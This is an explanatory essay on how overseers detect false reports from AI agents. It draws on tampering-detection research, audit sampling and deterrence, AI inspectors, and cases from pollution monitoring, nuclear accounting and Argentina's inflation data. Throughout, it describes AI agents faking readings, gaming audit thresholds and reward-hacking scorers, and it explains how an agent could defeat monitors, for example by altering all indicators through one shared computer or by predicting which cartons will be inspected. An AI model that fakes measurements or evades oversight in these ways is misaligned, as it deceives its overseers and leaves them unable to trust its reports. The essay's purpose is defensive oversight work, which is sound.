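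On the stories, all the probing techniques beat the simplest methods, but none came close to the probe trained on true answers. A probe trained only on trusted stories did worse than random guessing, so what it learned from the easy cases was misleading in the harder ones. Probing for evidence of tampering helped somewhat on text properties. On function correctness, where even predicting the readings was hard, no technique beat the simplest methods.

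The best technique depends on botched attempts to fake the readings, which the last two datasets lack. A program that passes some tests and fails others may simply be wrong. In the vault, an honest failure tends to make all the readings bad, while a failed fake tends to make them disagree, as when a thief tampers with only one of two cameras.

Repeated checks can expose an agent that fakes its readings. Suppose the workshop's agent fakes both the meter and the scale each week, and each fake works 90% of the time, independently of the other. Both work in 81% of weeks. The chance that both work in all ten of ten weeks is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one fake fails during that time is about 88%.

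These datasets are much easier than the vault. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no agent was trying to evade the detector. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Asking a chatbot would have solved some of the datasets, since GPT-4 had supplied the correct answers for the stories. Roger and colleagues excluded that method because they wanted to study cases where a model can work out more than people can, and they expected a chatbot in those cases to give the answer a person would believe.

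### Later results

The best scores have since improved. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) repeated the test on two of the datasets. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the original report. The paper warns against comparing the results directly, because small differences in training may explain the gap.

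The paper's own method, ACE, may matter more when an agent's faked readings are always consistent. It trains two classifiers that must both be right on the trusted cases but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns to predict good readings and the other the real outcome. ACE doesn't use the untrusted readings, so it doesn't need any of them to be inconsistent. It scored within 0.01 of the best probe on the diamond programs, and on the stories it beat the simplest methods but not the probe.

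Someone has to set the minimum share of untrusted cases on which ACE's classifiers should disagree. In the tampering test, this was 10%, and about 10% of the cases were fake. In other experiments, ACE was less accurate when the setting was far from the true share. An overseer usually doesn't know how often an agent tampers.

Another approach is to look for anything unusual in how a model reaches its output, without first defining tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considers this for a vault with several cameras. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on models with planted quirks. Some did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Similarly, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes that lie detectors tested on Liars' Bench,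 a 2025 benchmark, failed to generalise from one type of lie to another.

Training a model to be honest might make such detectors unnecessary, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that methods that reward behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind against measurements, but they have no measurements of sunshine. An honest AI gives its best guess on every question, while another AI gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. If the developers make no mistakes in training, both AIs earn full marks, so the rewards can't ensure that training produces the honest one.

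The theorem does not show that dishonest models are likely, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. If this works, the model will answer as it would for an ideal evaluator, even though nobody can provide one.

A protected indicator lets the overseer check whatever it measures without relying on the agent's report. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody could check the answer directly until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in 1846. He found the planet about one degree from its calculated position.

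### Whether more indicators make a consistent fake harder

Each added indicator gives the agent one more thing to fake. At the earlier prices, faking both the meter reading and the shipping weight costs $130, a quarter of the $520 cost of making the missing parts. If the overseer also requires $2,000 in payments from independent customers, a consistent fake costs $2,130, about four times as much as doing the work. More indicators also give a fake more chances to fail and leave inconsistent readings.

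This reasoning assumes that the agent has to fake each indicator separately. Suppose the meter readings, carton weights and payment records all pass through one computer that the agent administers. A single program could then alter all three, and altering 30 would take little more effort. The indicators would also never disagree with one another. If the program works in 90% of weeks, they all support the false report in those weeks and all show the true output in the others.

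An overseer should count the separate routes by which readings arrive. Twenty cameras connected to one recorder are little better than one camera if the agent can alter the recorder. For each reading, the overseer can list everything between the event and their own screen, including networks, passwords, repair firms and any AI agent that prepares a summary. Anything on every list could be used to fake all the readings so that they agree. Moving one reading to a separate route, such as having the power company send its figures directly to the overseer, may help more than adding ten indicators to the existing route.

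It's not clear how many kinds of work allow this. Roger and colleagues think that for many tasks, overseers could prevent most failures by measuring concrete, short-term outcomes. For example, an AI that runs a power plant might fail to generate electricity and hide this by buying power and reselling it, or by hacking the meters. The overseer could also check fuel deliveries and the heat from the plant. But a reader commenting on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a LessWrong post about the work, objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks we want AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues themselves call alignment research a difficult case, because people may not be able to recognise good intermediate work until someone has solved the whole problem.

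## Choosing what to inspect, how often, and who inspects

The workshop's electricity meter runs all week and costs almost nothing to read, but overseers can't use it to determine whether the parts are defective or ever reached the cartons. An inspector who opens the cartons can check both. But if a visit costs $300, weekly visits would cost $15,600 a year, and the inspector would still see only some of the cartons. Overseers therefore tend to read cheap indicators all the time and send an inspector occasionally.

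The overseer can use the indicators to decide where to send the inspector, then calibrate them against the true counts from inspections. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of China's real-time air pollution monitors, found that once the monitors were running, officials acted against local firms more often and chose their targets better, and pollution fell.

Overseers of AI face the same trade-off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that carefully checking every action of a very powerful model would cost too much. Checking only some actions would probably prevent harm in the average case but could miss rare, serious failures. The paper proposes adding a cheaper AI judge that checks far more of the model's actions, though less accurately.

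### The chance that a sample finds a fault

In a week when the scale is broken, the agent makes 8,000 parts, reports 10,000 and leaves 40 of its 200 cartons empty. If *D* of *N* cartons are empty and an inspector opens *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one empty carton is

1 − (*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1).

Each fraction is the chance that the next carton is full, given that all the earlier ones were. If the inspector opens ten cartons, the fractions run from 160/200 to 151/191 and multiply to about 0.10, so the chance of finding an empty carton is about 90%. The size of the shipment hardly matters if the share of empty cartons stays the same. If 400 of 2,000 cartons were empty, opening ten would give an 89% chance of finding an empty one.

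Small frauds are much harder to catch. With ten empty cartons out of 200, the chance of finding one drops to 41%, and with two it is only 10%. To raise that 10% to 95%, the inspector would have to open 155 cartons.

The agent could also spread the shortage evenly by putting 40 parts in every carton instead of 50. An inspector could then find the shortage by opening a single carton, but only if they count the parts.

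These figures hold only if the agent can't tell which cartons the inspector will open. Suppose the inspector usually works near the door, and the agent stacks all 40 empty cartons in the back half of the room. If nine of the ten opened cartons come from the front and one from the back, the chance of catching the agent falls from 90% to 40%, and if all ten come from the front, it falls to zero. It is also zero if the agent fetches the cartons for the inspector and brings only full ones. The overseer should therefore draw carton numbers at random from the whole shipment after the agent has sealed it, and leave the agent no time to refill the chosen ones.

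### Air pollution on the days nobody measures

Knowing when an inspection will happen can help a cheat as much as knowing which carton will be inspected. In the United States, many monitoring sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, because staff have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. Running a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily measurements. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the measurement dates for the coming year. Counties that exceed the national limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for roads.

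Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored days with the other five days of each six-day cycle. The study covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. On average, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Neither weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most likely cause. Sites that measured every day showed no gap. At 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared afterwards, mainly because pollution rose on the days when the sites would have been measuring.

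The average hides larger gaps where counties had more to lose. When the previous month's particle level had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit, the gap was over 7%. If particles near the ground followed the satellite readings, a county that averaged 15 on monitored days would really average

15 × (1/6 + 5/6 × 1.07) = 15.9.

That condition matters because the satellite takes one reading through the whole depth of the atmosphere each morning, while the monitors average readings of the air near the ground over a day.

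Zou could not identify the polluters, but found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings on monitored days, in which they ask people to drive less and save energy. The monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can't explain the whole pollution gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually have spare capacity and could move work between days.

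Random dates would make gaming the schedule harder, but the staff who handle the filters need notice, and a secret list drawn up in January might leak. Measuring every third day also helped. At sites on that schedule, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found signs of gaming at those far from any daily monitor. An overseer who checks an AI agent's work by computer needs no field staff, so they can pick the moment at random.

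### Core samples from village roads

Advance notice of an inspection does less harm when the evidence stays in place. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2006) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800 each. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. After the money had been allocated but before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would present their findings at a public village meeting. This group contained 283 villages, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*.

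Olken's own engineers then worked out what each road had actually cost. They dug ten holes, 40 cm square, at random points on the finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel in each. They multiplied these measurements by the road's length and width to get the total quantities. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material always gets lost during construction, so the team also built four 60-metre test roads from known quantities of material and measured how much of it the engineers failed to find.

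In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this by about 8 percentage points. Villages reported prices almost accurately but exaggerated quantities, which are much harder for an outsider to verify.

The threat of an audit, rather than any correction auditors imposed, reduced the losses. The engineers finished measuring before the final audits took place, and villages that had already been audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and do not prove theft. The auditors' scores were still informative, since villages with better paperwork had less money missing.

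Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of spending remained unaccounted for. Prosecutions were rare, and the threat worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Some of the corruption may have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages, though Olken notes that officials might have hired them because relatives worked harder. The estimated losses also depend on the test roads, and one version of the analysis put the audits' effect on the road itself at only 4.8 percentage points.

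Olken separately tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total losses did not clearly fall. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' participation reduced losses where no audit was coming but not where one was, perhaps because villagers left the work to the auditors. An overseer who adds an inspector should check that customers and staff keep looking for problems themselves.

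### Whether a penalty deters an AI agent

Leaving cartons empty costs the agent almost nothing, so the earlier condition for when faking pays becomes simpler. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

The workshop saves $200 of plastic and $60 of electricity by not making 2,000 parts. If an inspector visits in one random week out of ten and has a 90% chance of finding an empty carton, the chance of detection is 9%. To deter the workshop, the penalty must exceed $260 ÷ 0.09, or about $2,900. If the inspector visited every other week, $580 would be enough. In the economist Gary Becker's classic model, deterrence depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so rare inspections with heavy fines deter as well as frequent ones with light fines.

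For an AI agent, a lower score in training can take the place of a fine. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether Becker's trade-off holds in this setting. They trained small language models to write answers that scored well with an imperfect AI scorer. They audited a random share of the answers, replacing the original score with a better measure of quality and imposing a penalty if the original had been much too high.

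One experiment varied the share of audited answers and adjusted the fine to keep the expected penalty the same. Raising the share from 2% to 20% made independent AI judges prefer the trained model's answers about 4 percentage points more often. Rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits, plausibly because the model learns from examples in training and not from the announced odds of an audit. Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% audit rate would penalise at most about ten of them. The experiment used models with under 2 billion parameters that wrote single answers, so its results are only suggestive for agents that work for hours.

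The overseer can also withdraw an agent's permissions or replace it. Either step limits the damage even if it doesn't deter cheating, and one discovery can protect many sites. If the same model runs 50 workshops and cheats in all of them, with a 9% chance of detection at each, the chance that at least one inspector catches it is 1 − 0.91⁵⁰, or about 99%. The overseer can then investigate all 50.

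It is less certain whether the *threat* of losing permissions changes what an agent does at work. An agent that starts each job with no memory of the last can't learn from an earlier punishment, and it can respond to a rule only if it knows or guesses the rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, gave five commercial models a choice between reporting truthfully and hiding information. When the instructions spelled out the payoffs, the models switched almost every time to whichever choice the audit rule favoured, but they switched much less often when they had to infer the payoffs. Telling an agent about inspections may therefore deter it, but the agent may also exploit any gap in the inspection rule.

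### Random and targeted inspections

Inspectors will probably find more faults per visit if they target weeks when the meter and the agent's report disagree than if they inspect all weeks equally often, as long as the agent doesn't adapt.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the models may have begun to adapt to the audit rule. One version audited an answer only when the main scorer rated it much higher than a second scorer did. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, much as the Chinese cities reported pollution just under the limit. The researchers call this only a first sign of evasion. Random audits improved the models just as much per audit, and their cost stayed predictable as the models changed.

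Choosing what to check based on the agent's own report is riskier. In the work by Zhang and colleagues, a model answered a question and then rated how much each part of the question had influenced its answer. The checkers tested a part by changing it several times and seeing whether the answer changed. If they tested mainly the parts the model rated as important, the model lost points for reporting honestly. Suppose changing one part alters the answer half the time, and the model correctly reports 0.5. Three tests can't give a rate of exactly 0.5, so the correct report still has an average squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.083. A model that reports zero instead avoids the test and loses no points.

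Giving the model a bonus for each part reported and checked created the opposite problem, because the model gained by claiming irrelevant parts had mattered. Zhang and colleagues solved this by giving every part some chance of being tested, whatever the model reported. In the workshop, an overseer who inspects only after the agent mentions a problem gives the agent a reason to stop mentioning problems.

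The overseer could use seven of every ten visits to check the weeks with the largest mismatches and choose the other three by lottery from all weeks. The lottery visits also let the overseer estimate how common false reports are. If 10 out of 100 randomly chosen reports are false, the overall rate is probably between 4% and 16%. Visits to suspicious weeks give little information about the overall rate because those weeks aren't a random sample.

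### Who chooses and pays the inspector

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories in the most polluting industries must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably skipped measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the audit system for a random half of 473 factories over two years, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit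 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories kept airborne particles from boilers within the limit, including 73% only just within it. The engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the factories covered by the reform, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining.

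The reform also lowered average pollution at the factories, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the deterrence condition, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

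Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The reduction in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. Over a longer period, the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors.

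An inspector may not stay independent even if the party being inspected didn't choose them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities where outside firms run the air monitoring stations. The cities did not choose these firms, but some gave them other contracts, and pollution readings fell around the time of signing. An agent that handles the workshop's purchasing could likewise give the inspector's company a cleaning contract. The overseer should therefore choose and pay the inspector, look for other dealings between the inspector and the agent, and have someone else repeat some of the inspections.

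### When the inspector is another AI model

An AI inspector has no salary to protect, but it may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or base architecture. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend as models become more capable. Using another company's best model as the inspector may therefore provide less independence than it seems to.

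Suppose two AI inspectors each miss 20% of false reports. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same report 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the rate doubles to 8%, because 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Using probes to read models' internal activity reduces the share of false claims that two AI overseers both accept, but it doesn't make their errors independent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two overseers that judged claims from text both accepted 13.3% of the false ones. Probes reduced this to 9.1%. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text-based judgements (0.28 compared with 0.25).

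Favouritism is another risk. Wang and colleagues found that AI scorers overrated models from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations more than scorers from other families did. Training did not widen this advantage. The kind of answer a scorer rewarded had a larger effect. Models trained against a scorer that rewarded confident detail invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies in 97 to 100% of tests. Models trained against another scorer, which rewarded the appearance of diligence, left 67 to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. If an inspector's verdicts feed into training, the agent can learn whatever behaviour the inspector rewards.

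AI judges tend to trust an agent's confident account of its own work, so giving the inspector different evidence may help more than using a different model. An AI inspector that relies on the agent's report and photographs the agent chose can be wrong for the same reasons as the agent. A courier's count of ten randomly chosen cartons would give the inspector evidence that didn't come from the agent.

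The overseer can test an AI inspector by mixing reports it knows are false, some written by people and some by different models, with the ordinary ones. If the inspector catches all of 20 such reports, its miss rate on reports of that kind is probably below 14%, because an inspector that missed 14% would have only a 5% chance of catching all 20. The test reports must look like ordinary work so that the inspector can't recognise them as tests. They can't reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test, so a person should still open some of the cartons.

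## Deciding whether a mismatch means a false report

The workshop's agent reports making 10,000 parts, but the meter shows 2,100 kWh instead of the expected 2,500, a gap four times the typical error. The agent may have exaggerated, but the gap could also have four other causes.

| Explanation | Example in the workshop | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| False report | The agent made 8,000 parts and claimed 10,000 | About a fifth of the cartons and payments are missing, and the agent's log shows that it had the lower count |
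| Honest mistake | The agent counted one order twice | The same shortfall, but the double entry is visible in the agent's working |
| Drifting instrument | The meter has started to read 16% low | A heater of known power adds too little to the reading |
| Changed relation | A new mould needs less electricity | The meter passes the heater test and the cartons are full, but a new supervised count no longer fits the line |
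| Chance | Several small errors happened to add up | The gap disappears in later weeks |

A false report and an honest mistake are the hardest to tell apart, because the parts are missing either way. The agent's past errors can help, since honest mistakes should lower the reported figure about as often as they raise it. If 18 of its last 20 errors raised the figure, carelessness is a poor explanation, because errors equally likely to go either way would raise it at least that often only about once in 5,000 times. The agent might still not intend to deceive anyone. For example, if it rechecks only disappointing totals, most of the errors left uncorrected will be ones that raise the figure.

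An innocent explanation also has to account for every discrepancy, and North Korea's story about old waste did not. Sometimes nobody has the observation that would settle the matter, as in the dispute over Russia's night lights.

### How large a gap should raise an alarm

Nuclear inspectors set their alarm levels with a calculation that works like a bank statement. For each period between two stocktakes, the plant's operator calculates

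MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*.

*PB* is the material present at the beginning, *X* is what arrived, *Y* is what left and *PE* is what the operator finds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg, it should have 30 kg left. If the operator finds 27 kg, MUF is 3 kg.

When a plant handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, MUF should be zero, and any other value needs an explanation. A mismatch also needs an explanation when an AI agent claims to have issued a refund, because the payment either exists or doesn't. But plants that dissolve fuel or process powder almost always have some MUF, because these materials can't be measured exactly. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the standard error to expect for each type of plant, from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for separating plutonium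 from used fuel. In the example, 300 kg passed through the plant, so a standard error of 1% is 3 kg. A gap of 3 kg or more would appear by chance about one time in six.

The alarm level determines how often inspectors investigate a plant where nothing is missing, and how often they overlook a real loss. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and set the level at 1.645 standard errors. To have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, a loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above that level. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore

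3.29 × relative error × amount of material handled.

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) applies this formula to the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was then in start-up testing. Marvin Miller of MIT estimated in 1990 that with a 1% error and one stocktake a year, the smallest detectable loss would be 246 kg of plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb.

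Miller's figure implies a standard error of about 75 kg, from which the chances at other alarm levels follow:

| Alarm level | False alarm when nothing is missing | Detects a loss of 8 kg | Detects a loss of 246 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 46% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 123 kg | 5% | 6% | 95% |
| 174 kg | 1% | 1.3% | 83% |

No alarm level can reliably detect an 8 kg loss at a plant this large, because the alarm is almost as likely to sound when nothing is missing as when 8 kg is. Measurement error grows with the amount of material a plant handles, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. With a 1% error and yearly stocktakes, accounting alone could meet the 8 kg goal only at plants that handle less than about 240 kg a year. Someone at a larger plant could take 8 kg and leave every record truthful, relying on measurement error to hide the loss.

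More frequent stocktakes reduce the amount of material in each calculation. Miller found that weekly stocktakes would detect the sudden removal of 8 kg, but a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate the material still inside the equipment, but this adds error. Slow theft is harder to detect. Adding up many weekly results averages out random errors, but not the error from an instrument that always reads slightly high.

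Gaps at plants have often taken years to explain. At a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator said that powder had stuck inside the equipment, but its measurements of the powder had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if they had shown all 69 kg in the equipment, a bomb's worth could still have been missing. The operator resisted opening the equipment until a campaign group made the gap public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in late 1996 announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

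A mismatch can also reveal a real loss that nobody has lied about. In 2005, staff at the Thorp plant in Britain noticed that less plutonium had reached a measuring tank than the records implied. A pipe had been leaking for eight months, and the escaped liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety instruments had failed to reveal it.

Lyman argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, since missing a single bomb's worth of material would be catastrophic. That is reasonable where lowering the alarm threshold would catch many more thefts. At Rokkasho it would mostly produce more investigations, so inspectors also need better measurements and other evidence, such as seals and cameras. According to the IAEA's glossary, though, an anomaly on a camera or seal does not necessarily mean anyone removed material, and inspectors ultimately have to measure the material itself.

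### How likely a flagged report is to be false

Suppose 5% of an agent's reports are false, and a check flags 90% of the false ones and 2.5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 reports, 50 are false and the check flags 45 of them. It also flags about 24 of the 950 honest reports. The chance that a flagged report is false is therefore

45 ÷ (45 + 23.75) = 65%.

About one accusation in three would be wrong, even though the check rarely flags an honest report. That share depends heavily on how common false reports are, which the overseer can estimate by inspecting randomly chosen reports. If 0.5% of reports are false, a flagged report has only a 15% chance of being false. If 12% are false, roughly the rate that Advani's airline and retail results imply for claims of success, the chance is 83%.

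Now suppose a second check has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first. It flags 90% of the 45 false reports, leaving 40.5, and 2.5% of the 23.75 honest ones, leaving 0.6. The chance that a report with two flags is false is

40.5 ÷ (40.5 + 0.6) = 99%.

If the second check clears the report instead, the chance drops to 16%, which is still three times the original 5%.

The 99% figure holds only if the two checks make mistakes independently. If a new mould caused the first false flag by saving electricity, a second electricity meter would raise the same flag. If the second check flags half of the honest reports that the first one flagged, a report flagged by both is false only 77% of the time.

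### The meter reading in the workshop

If errors follow a bell curve and the overseer knows the line and its typical error exactly, an honest report will produce a reading at least four typical errors too low about once in 30,000 weeks. Once in 500 weeks is more realistic, because the overseer estimated both from just twelve weeks. Both figures account only for chance, so neither is enough to conclude that the agent is almost certainly lying.

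Drifting meters and new moulds are probably more common still. Suppose they produce a gap this large in one honest week out of 100. Suppose also that 50 reports in 1,000 are false, and that 20 of those exaggerate by enough to produce such a gap. Among the 950 honest weeks, about two will show the gap by chance and 9.5 because something has changed. The chance that the report is false is then

20 ÷ (20 + 1.9 + 9.5) = 64%.

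More weeks of calibration would reduce the two cases caused by chance, but not the other 9.5. The overseer needs different evidence, such as the number of cartons the courier collected. If the courier collected 200, and ten opened at random each hold 50 good parts, then the parts exist, and either the meter or the line is wrong or some parts came from stock.

If the courier collected only 160 cartons, a faulty meter can't explain the shortfall, though some finished cartons may still be on the workshop floor. Suppose the courier's count is this low in 90% of weeks when the report is false and only 2% of weeks when it is accurate. The chance that the report is false then rises from 64% to about 99%. The overseer still doesn't know whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

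### Argentina's missing inflation

In Argentina, economists had to rule out the innocent explanations for a mismatch one at a time. Inflation passed 12% in 2006, and in January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the staff responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10% that year, while people surveyed expected as much as 30%. Private economists began tracking small baskets of goods and found much higher inflation than INDEC reported. The government replied that their samples were small and unrepresentative, and in 2011 it threatened several of the economists with fines and jail.

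Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, used a sample that the government could neither dismiss as small nor interfere with. From October 2007 to March 2011, software made a daily record of the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket. Cavallo combined the prices using INDEC's weights and compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods. Online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the official index rose by 8.38%.

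To test whether supermarket websites are a poor guide to inflation, Cavallo collected prices in the same way in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. Average online inflation in these countries was close to the official rate. It was 3.00% online and 3.19% officially in Chile, and 27.43% online and 29.38% officially in Venezuela. Month-to-month movements matched less well, especially in Brazil, where the supermarket had a smaller market share.

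That left explanations specific to Argentina:

- *The shop was unusual.* A small online-only supermarket for richer customers also showed inflation far above the official rate.
- *The shop charged more online.* A sample of its prices in January 2009 showed similar inflation on the shelves. If shelf prices had followed the official index, online customers would have been paying nearly 50% more than other customers by 2011.
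- *INDEC sampled goods under price controls.* The website labelled these goods, and Cavallo found 597 of them. Their prices jumped when the controls ended, and over time they rose about as fast as the rest.
- *INDEC used a different method.* Cavallo copied the published recipe for a basket of 45 basic foods. Its cost rose by 91% online and 31% officially.

The gap kept growing for more than three years, which chance could not explain. The official rate also rose and fell with the online rate, at about a third of its level, and errors from relying on a single shop would have disrupted those short-term movements first. Cavallo found that an index built from one third of each day's online inflation closely resembled the official one, and suggested that somebody was changing the final totals rather than thousands of individual prices. That remains a guess, and a simple one-third rule does not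 explain what happened when farmers blocked roads in March 2008. Online prices jumped, so the official food basket should have shown a smaller jump, but it barely moved.

Cavallo's data start after the government took over INDEC, so they can't show that the two rates used to agree in Argentina. The government's own accounts provide some of that evidence. The price index used to calculate real GDP moved closely with consumer prices from 1994 to 2006, then rose significantly faster from 2007. The government also raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which suggests it didn't believe its own inflation figures.

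Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must supply it with accurate data. The IMF found Argentina in breach of that duty in July 2011 (IMF 2016). On 1 February 2013 it censured the country and gave it until 29 September to correct its inflation and GDP figures (IMF 2013). Argentina missed the deadline, and the IMF lifted the censure only in November 2016, after a new government had strengthened the statistics agency, INDEC, and brought both figures into line with international standards.

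Proving who was responsible took longer. In August 2024 a court sentenced Guillermo Moreno, a former domestic trade secretary, to three years in prison over the manipulation of INDEC's data. Moreno maintained that the court had found the statistics correct, according to MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024). An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2025 but refused to add a charge of falsifying public documents. La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos* reports that Moreno pressed officials for confidential data and for changes to the method between Easter 2006 and January 2007. Cavallo's price data, which begin nine months later, are strong evidence that the published figures were false, but they can't identify who falsified them.

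A new dispute about INDEC has a different cause. Its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 after the government delayed an updated inflation index, according to The Financial Express' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026). The existing index uses a basket from 2004, which gives services and transport less weight than the new one would. Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* reports an Argentine research centre's estimate that the newer basket would have added about 11% to measured inflation since December 2023. Camarano and Matera's *INDEC* reports that in September 2026 a government spokesman conceded that the method needed updating but ruled out a change because an election year was approaching. Every price in the index could be accurate and the total still too low. An index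 built from supermarket website prices with the old weights would not reveal this, because it would share the error.

### Before accusing or acting

An overseer who finds a mismatch should first secure any evidence that could disappear, such as the meter's raw data, the agent's logs and some unopened cartons. They should then test the instrument and, before looking at more evidence, write down what each remaining explanation predicts.

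The overseer should then ask the agent how it arrived at 10,000, without mentioning the meter, before giving it a chance to explain the mismatch. An AI agent can produce a plausible excuse in seconds, so an explanation should count only if it leads to something the overseer can check. If the agent says 2,000 parts came from stock, earlier weeks should show 2,000 more parts made than shipped.

Some precautions can't wait for certainty. Suppose an action gains the overseer *B* if the report is false and costs *K* if it is honest. The action is worthwhile if the chance of a false report is higher than

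*K* ÷ (*K* + *B*).

Holding back one payment for a day might cost $50 if the report is honest and save $1,000 if it is false, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a false report is above about 5%. Replacing the agent might cost $6,000 if the report is honest and save $2,000 if it is false, so it is worthwhile only above 75%. The probability is 64% after the meter reading alone, so the overseer should hold the payment and keep the agent. Replacing the agent makes sense once the courier's count raises the probability to 99%.

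Developers need to be particularly careful with penalties in training. If they penalise the agent whenever its report disagrees with the meter, including when the meter is wrong, the agent may learn to report whatever fits the meter reading. Its reports would then agree with the meter without being more accurate, and the overseer could no longer use one to check the other.

The overseer should also decide in advance how long a gap can stay unexplained and what happens after that. For example, they might pay only for the 8,000 parts that the evidence supports until someone accounts for the rest. Without a deadline, the reporter can benefit from delay, as Argentina's government did for years.

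## Applying the checks to AI agents that run laboratories, shops, robots and data centres

AI systems already run real laboratories and small shops, and people have compared some of their claims with physical evidence. Researchers have also tested robot agents in simulated homes and worked out how much one can learn from a power meter about the computing in a data centre. Claims about that computing usually come from the company or government that operates the chips, not from an agent.

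### A laboratory that judged its own results

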